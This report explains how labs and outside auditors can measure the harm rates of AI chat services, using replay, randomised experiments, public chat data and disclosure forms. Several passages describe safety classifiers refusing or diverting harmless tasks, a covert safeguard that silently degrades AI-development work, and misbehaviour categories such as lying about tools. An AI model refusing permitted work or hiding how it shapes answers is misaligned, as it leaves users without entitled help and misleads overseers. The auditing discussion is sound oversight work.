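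### Add a small experiment to measure users' reactions

A grader can judge whether a replayed answer is harmful, but not whether the user would have followed the advice, felt worse or come back the next day, because no user read that answer. The log contains users' reactions to the original answers, but comparing those reactions between models may be confounded if users chose their own models.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment can supply what is missing. Replay provides the answers that each model would have written, and the experiment measures how people react to such answers when chance decides which model they get. Let x be the conversation so far, t the text of an answer and Y the outcome. The value of model a is

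V(a) = Eₓ[ E_t[ score(x, t) ] ], where score(x, t) = E[Y | x, t, in the experiment]

The inner average is over the answers that model a writes when the lab replays x, and the outer average is over conversations. The large log doesn't appear in the formula. It can reduce noise in the estimate of score(x, t) but can't correct a biased comparison.

Suppose half of all readers like terse answers and half like full ones. Terse answers satisfy 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, while full answers satisfy 50% of the first group and 90% of the second. Model A writes tersely 90% of the time and model B 20% of the time. Readers who like terse answers all choose A, and the others all choose B.

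| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users in the log | 86% | 78% |
| Satisfied users if everyone had this model | 61% | 68% |

Model A looks better than model B in the log, but B satisfies more readers. In a randomised experiment, terse answers satisfy 60% of readers and full ones 70%. Weighting these rates by each model's shares of terse and full answers in the replay gives the correct satisfaction rates for both models, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% = 61% for A and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68% for B.

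The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and for those, comparing the randomised groups directly would also give an unbiased average. Replay is useful because it makes the estimate more precise and also gives estimates for particular kinds of conversation. With 100 readers per model, a direct comparison has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. Scoring terse and full answers across both groups, then weighting those scores by the replayed shares, reduces it to about 4.7 points, roughly what doubling the number of readers would achieve.

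#### The five assumptions

| Assumption | How a chat service could break it |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch models after assignment |
| Replay produces the answers the model would give in live use, and the experiment includes comparable answers | The simulated browser behaves differently from the real one |
| The same answer would get the same reaction from the same user in the log, in the experiment and after launch | Users see the model's name and rate the same text differently |
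| Once the conversation and the model are fixed, nothing else about the user affects the answer | The model has a memory of the user that the lab didn't replay |
| The experiment's conversations come from the population of interest | Only volunteers take part |

Repeated interaction breaks the fourth assumption. Suppose a user is in distress but hasn't mentioned it. The first answer depends only on her question and the model. Her distress then affects how she reacts to that answer and what she writes next, which influences the second answer. Her distress has therefore affected both what the model wrote and how she felt afterwards. Replaying her old messages doesn't help, because she wrote them in reply to a different model. For now, the theorem applies only to single answers by models that keep no memory between users.

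#### Results on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data. In the first test, 20 systems each summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a language model graded the summaries. They then simulated four types of reader, a log in which readers favoured certain systems, and a small experiment. They measured regret on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the average loss in quality from choosing the system that the estimate recommends instead of the best one.

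| Data used to score the summaries | 2,000 logged, 20 randomised | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were 20 randomised outcomes, but with 200, the experiment alone did as well as any method that used the log. Most of these differences are too small to trust. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its two results with 20 outcomes, 0.0170 and 0.0140, should differ only by chance.

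The log alone did surprisingly well here, but it did worse when the researchers changed the outcome so that only near-perfect summaries satisfied readers. Average regret then rose to about 0.048 with the log alone, 0.042 with pooled data and 0.038 with the experiment alone. Many safety outcomes have a similar threshold. For example, an answer about a dose may be harmless until one number is wrong.

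The doubly robust correction also had mixed results in this test. With 20,000 logged outcomes, it reduced the average error in the models' estimated values from 0.048 to 0.039 when the scores came from the log alone. When the scores came from the experiment alone, it nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161, because a correction based on a few hundred outcomes is noisy.

The second test used real software bugs and fixes that AI agents had proposed. One method used the log only to learn which features of a fix to look at, such as its size and how narrowly it targeted the bug, and used the experiment to score them. When the outcome depended on just those features, this method's regret was 0.004 lower than that of the best log-based method. When users gave full weight to whether the fix worked, its regret was 0.042 higher. Its advantage disappeared once users gave about a quarter of that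 weight to whether the fix worked. Similarly, a lab that uses thumbs-up ratings to decide which features of an answer matter could miss the ones that make it harmful.

Both tests simulated the log and the experiment by sampling from stored answers, and each model had only one answer per task. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

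## Check a lab's figures from outside

Replay, holdouts and inverse propensity weighting require private logs or control of the router. Outside auditors often have neither, so what they can check depends on how much access they get.

| Access | What an auditor can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | How the service handles the auditor's own prompts, and how often it refuses or switches models | The harm rate in real traffic, and which part of the system caused a behaviour |
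| Aggregate tables | Whether the figures fit together, and whether they jump when the product changes | Whether the lab sampled and graded correctly |
| Logs and experiment records | The sampling, grading, propensities and analysis | Conversations the lab never kept, and choices its router never made |

### Public product: the tests of Fable 5

Anyone with an account can send prompts and grade the answers, but they may not know which model wrote each answer. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers blocked many of the independent testers' prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but tests of AI models contain far more hard science and security questions than ordinary sessions.

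Two testing companies, Artificial Analysis (2026) and Vals AI (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026), ran many tests on the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results and those of other groups.

| Test | Tester | Tasks refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (real-world work tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 2% |
| Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
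| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and hallucination) | Artificial Analysis | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | The test's own evaluators | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam reported separately on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its questions secret, didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days.

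Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The whole drop comes from questions that Opus answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail about the next version to calculate a third kind of score. On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

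| Treatment of those 195 tasks | Tasks passed | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the successes | 60 of 262 | 22.9% | The service with fallback on |
| Count them all as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% | The service with fallback off |
| Leave them out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% | Fable 5.1 on tasks its classifiers allowed |

None of these figures is the model's own score on the whole test. If Fable 5.1 had done all 262 tasks alone, it could have passed anywhere from 28 to 223 of them (10.7% to 85.1%).

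An auditor should run each test twice, once with fallback off and once with it on. With fallback off, each refusal usually comes back with a category, such as biology or cybersecurity. With fallback on, the auditor sees what most app users would get, but UK AISI notes that Anthropic's platform then doesn't report why the first model declined. UK AISI also warns in its guide that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed.

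Figures also need to share a unit before they can be compared. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens (pieces of text) in its tests of Fable 5.1. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures can't show whether fallbacks became rarer.

Test results can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model then scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software test, about 10 points less than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier sending more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3%, about 19.5 points below Fable 5's June score. If the diverted tasks were typical, about half of all tasks (10 / 19.5) would have had to move to Opus to cause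 the drop. An auditor could test the explanation by comparing the share of tasks sent to Opus in the two runs.

### Why answers alone don't reveal the cause

Testers could find these fallbacks in the logs, but the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first used against AI development work left no such marker. Willison (2026) quotes the original description, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity), and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash centred on a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document. The critics were therefore relying on that document rather than on a pattern in the model's answers.

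Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains why testing generally can't identify which part of a system caused a behaviour. A model gives each possible next word w a probability P(w). Software that runs after the model can multiply that probability by Q(w)/P(w), where Q(w) is any probability the lab would prefer:

P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

This works for any target Q, provided the model gave some probability to every word that Q requires. But a different model could produce Q without any extra software. The two systems would then give the same answers at the same rates, so nobody could tell them apart by prompting them, however many prompts they used.

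Suppose that when users ask about a dangerous dose, model A names a dose 60% of the time and refers them to a pharmacist 40% of the time. A later layer multiplies the first probability by 1/6 and the second by 2.25, so users get a dose 10% of the time and a referral 90% of the time. A more cautious model could produce the same rates without the layer. If the lab sold model A to developers without the layer, it would name a dose six times as often as in the tests, while the cautious model would behave as before.

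An auditor can still detect that a system treats some topics differently. They could write programming tasks in two versions that differ only in their stated purpose, such as training a language model or training a weather model, and send the system one randomly chosen version of each. If the system passed 45% of the language-model tasks and 60% of the weather tasks, about 170 tasks of each kind would usually be enough to detect the gap. That would be good evidence that the stated purpose affects the quality of the answers, but it wouldn't show whether the lab had trained the model to behave this way or added a layer afterwards.

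Camargo's paper is conceptual and doesn't test any real products. Camargo says it doesn't establish that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial purposes. The result applies only to auditors who see nothing but outputs. Auditors who also have open weights, word probabilities or internal documents can narrow down the cause. Camargo also suggests that labs provide cryptographically signed records of the model, settings and code running at a given time. Auditors could use such a record to confirm that the lab ran the system it had declared, but not that the system was safe.

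### WildChat as a stand-in for private traffic

An auditor's own prompts can't show how common a harm is, because they aren't a sample of what people ask. WildChat, one of the two public collections in Kireyev's study of refusals, is closer to such a sample. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released.

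Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use WildChat for replay. They fed 100,000 of its conversations to each of three models and compared the resulting forecasts with the models' real misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

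Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give somewhat different figures in a blog post about the same project, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They say this may be because they analysed more models.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error, all categories | 2.44 | Roughly 3, for the same three models |
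| Mean error for misconduct by the model, if the grader sees its reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, if the grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The last row is the most relevant to outsiders, because labs rarely let them see a model's full reasoning.

Errors of this size make WildChat a weak check on a published rate. Suppose a lab publishes a rate of 0.2% for some harm, and an outsider's replay gives 0.5%. That gap is about as large as the average error, so it gives little reason to doubt the lab. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a replayed rate above 2.2% would be unusual enough to justify asking the lab for an explanation.

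In six categories that the researchers associate with agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, forecasts from WildChat had errors that were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 95% figure, a few very large errors must account for most of it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task. The real rates came from ChatGPT, not Codex, so the study provides even less evidence about coding agents.

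OpenAI did this validation itself, using its own graders and private rates. Outsiders can repeat the replay but can't compare its results with real traffic. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies'.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four labs. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A judge from another company would provide a stronger test. Other labs could also compare WildChat results with their own private rates.

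### Experiments in volunteers' browsers

Outsiders can also run randomised experiments without a company's cooperation, by changing what volunteers see in their own browsers. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranges search results at random to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic by ordering its results. Their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's comparison shopping service.

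That experiment concerns the order of results. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied default search engines in a separate field experiment. Requiring people to choose a search engine barely increased Bing's market share. But when the researchers made Bing the default for Google users, many didn't switch back, which is consistent with inattention. Google users paid to try Bing also came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep it. *Competition by Design* (2026) also tests default settings, along with other designs that regulators or courts might impose.

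An auditor could use the same approach to find out whether people prefer a chat service's default model or just leave it in place. The extension would preselect another available model for a random half of the volunteers. It could also add a warning to answers about drug doses and record whether people ask again. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes the basic steps for a news feed, which are to capture the content, change it, and insert new elements, such as a survey. The guide advises keeping delays short because a slow page could itself change how people behave.

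An extension can't change the router's decisions or reveal their probabilities, and it covers only volunteers who use the service in a browser. The lab may also be experimenting on the same people. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) lists the design of platforms' own experiments among the things outsiders don't know. Such experiments shouldn't bias the comparison, because the extension assigns people at random. But the result will be an average over several versions of the product, and the auditor won't know which ones.

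### Aggregate tables: check the arithmetic and the dates

An auditor who receives summary tables can begin by checking whether the numbers are consistent. Suppose the invented lab reports a harm rate of 0.216% overall, 0.148% for model A and 0.525% for model B. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, so B must have answered 18% of conversations:

(0.216 − 0.148) / (0.525 − 0.148) = 0.18

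If another table gives B's share as 30%, one of the figures is wrong or the tables cover different conversations. Readers can also check the margin of error against the number of graded conversations. For a simple random sample, a margin of 0.064 percentage points around 0.216% implies about 20,000 graded conversations. If the lab had graded 200,000, the margin would be about 0.02 percentage points.

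Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. The two figures may count different things, and the underlying task counts would show whether they do.

The auditor can then compare the tables with a dated list of product changes. Weekly figures for each model and kind of conversation, unlike a single monthly total, let the auditor spot a jump around the time of a change and reweight each model's results to the same mix of traffic.

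Consistent tables can still be wrong. If the graders missed half of the harmful responses everywhere, every total would still add up.

### Logs and experiment records: what to request

An auditor inside the lab can check how the lab produced its figures. If a record is missing, it may only be because nobody stored it, but the lab should still narrow any claim that depends on that record.

| Record to request | Warning sign if the lab can't produce it |
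|---|---|
| Intervention history, with dates and the accounts affected | An unlisted filter, default or price change may explain an improvement |
| Denominators by week, model and account type | The rate may have changed because the lab counted different users |
| Random-sample results, including conversations drawn but never graded | The lab may be relying on complaints, or its graders may have skipped difficult cases |
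| Propensities, with any later overrides | The lab may have no sound basis for claims about how a model would do under another router |
| All experiments, including unpublished and abandoned ones | The published result may be the best of many attempts |

The auditor should compare the lab's denominators with records from a system that the safety team doesn't run, such as billing. If the safety log contains 970,000 conversations and the billing records imply a million, 3% are missing from the log, and the auditor needs to find out whether the missing conversations have anything in common.

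The list of experiments should come from the software that assigns users to them, not from the team that wrote the safety claim. If a lab tests a useless safeguard in ten separate holdouts, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the lab publishes only that one, readers can't know about the other nine.

The auditor can supply the random seed for the sample after the lab has fixed the list of eligible conversations, which prevents the lab from choosing favourable ones. The auditor should also regrade some of the conversations that the lab's graders passed as harmless. The invented service's stratified sample includes nearly 14,000 ordinary conversations that the graders passed. If the auditor regrades 2,000 of them, each represents about 450 conversations in the full traffic, so a single missed case would raise the estimated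 number of harmful responses from 2,136 to about 2,586. Even if the auditor finds no missed cases, the usual bound for a clean sample allows for up to about 1,350 in the full traffic.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on serious incidents involving advanced AI models. None of these laws requires a lab to publish a harm rate with its denominator, or a full history of the interventions that affected that rate.

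| Law | Status | Incident reports | Denominators | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its general-purpose AI code | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | To the EU's AI Office without undue delay; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required | Safety measures only, mainly in confidential reports |
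| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To the state within 15 days; within 24 hours to an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required | General description of safety measures |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | To the state within 72 hours | Not required | General description of safety measures |

The EU's duty to report serious incidents covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. The code, a voluntary way to show compliance, comes closest to what an auditor needs. Companies that sign it agree to monitor their models after release, describe their safety measures to the AI Office, and analyse the causes of each serious incident, including any safeguard that failed. But they don't have to list prices, defaults or routing rules unless these are safety measures. The Commission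 can also demand documents and access to a model, so its evaluators could learn much more than the public does.

California's law covers a narrow set of incidents, such as deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. If a chatbot gave the carer a wrong dose for her father, this law wouldn't require the lab to report it. From 2027, state officials must produce yearly summaries of the incidents they receive. The law doesn't require these summaries to include usage figures, so a rise in incidents could reflect more use.

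New York has already amended its law once, so auditors should check the current text before relying on its deadlines.

### A disclosure form for one safety figure

A lab can publish this information before any law requires it. It could attach a one-page form to each safety figure, as in this example for the invented service.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety figure | 0.21% of conversations had a harmful response |
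| Exact question | How often did the service respond harmfully with its current router, E[Y(R)]? |
| Population and period | All 1,000,000 conversations that a model answered in one month |
| Numerator | About 2,136 harmful responses, estimated from 91 in the sample |
| Sample | Random: 6,000 of 100,000 sensitive conversations and 14,000 of 900,000 ordinary ones |
| 95% margin | ±0.054 percentage points, for sampling error only |
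| Grading | People graded all 20,000 without seeing the model's name, the "sensitive" label or any complaint |
| Outside check | An auditor regraded 2,000 ordinary conversations that had passed and found no harm; up to about 1,350 missed cases (0.135 points) remain possible |
| Interventions in force | Router sends 90% of sensitive and 10% of ordinary conversations to model B; a filter blocks some requests |
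| Changes during the month | None to the models, router, filter, defaults or prices |
| Left out | 2,000 requests that the filter blocked before a model could answer; people who had already left the service |
| Estimate without the router | About 0.49% (±0.17 points) if model A had answered everyone |
| Complaints that month | 54, not used in the estimate |
| Related experiments | One test of B against A before the router launched, with its plan and full results attached |
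| Records open to auditors | Change log, propensities, sampling list, grades and a list of all experiments |
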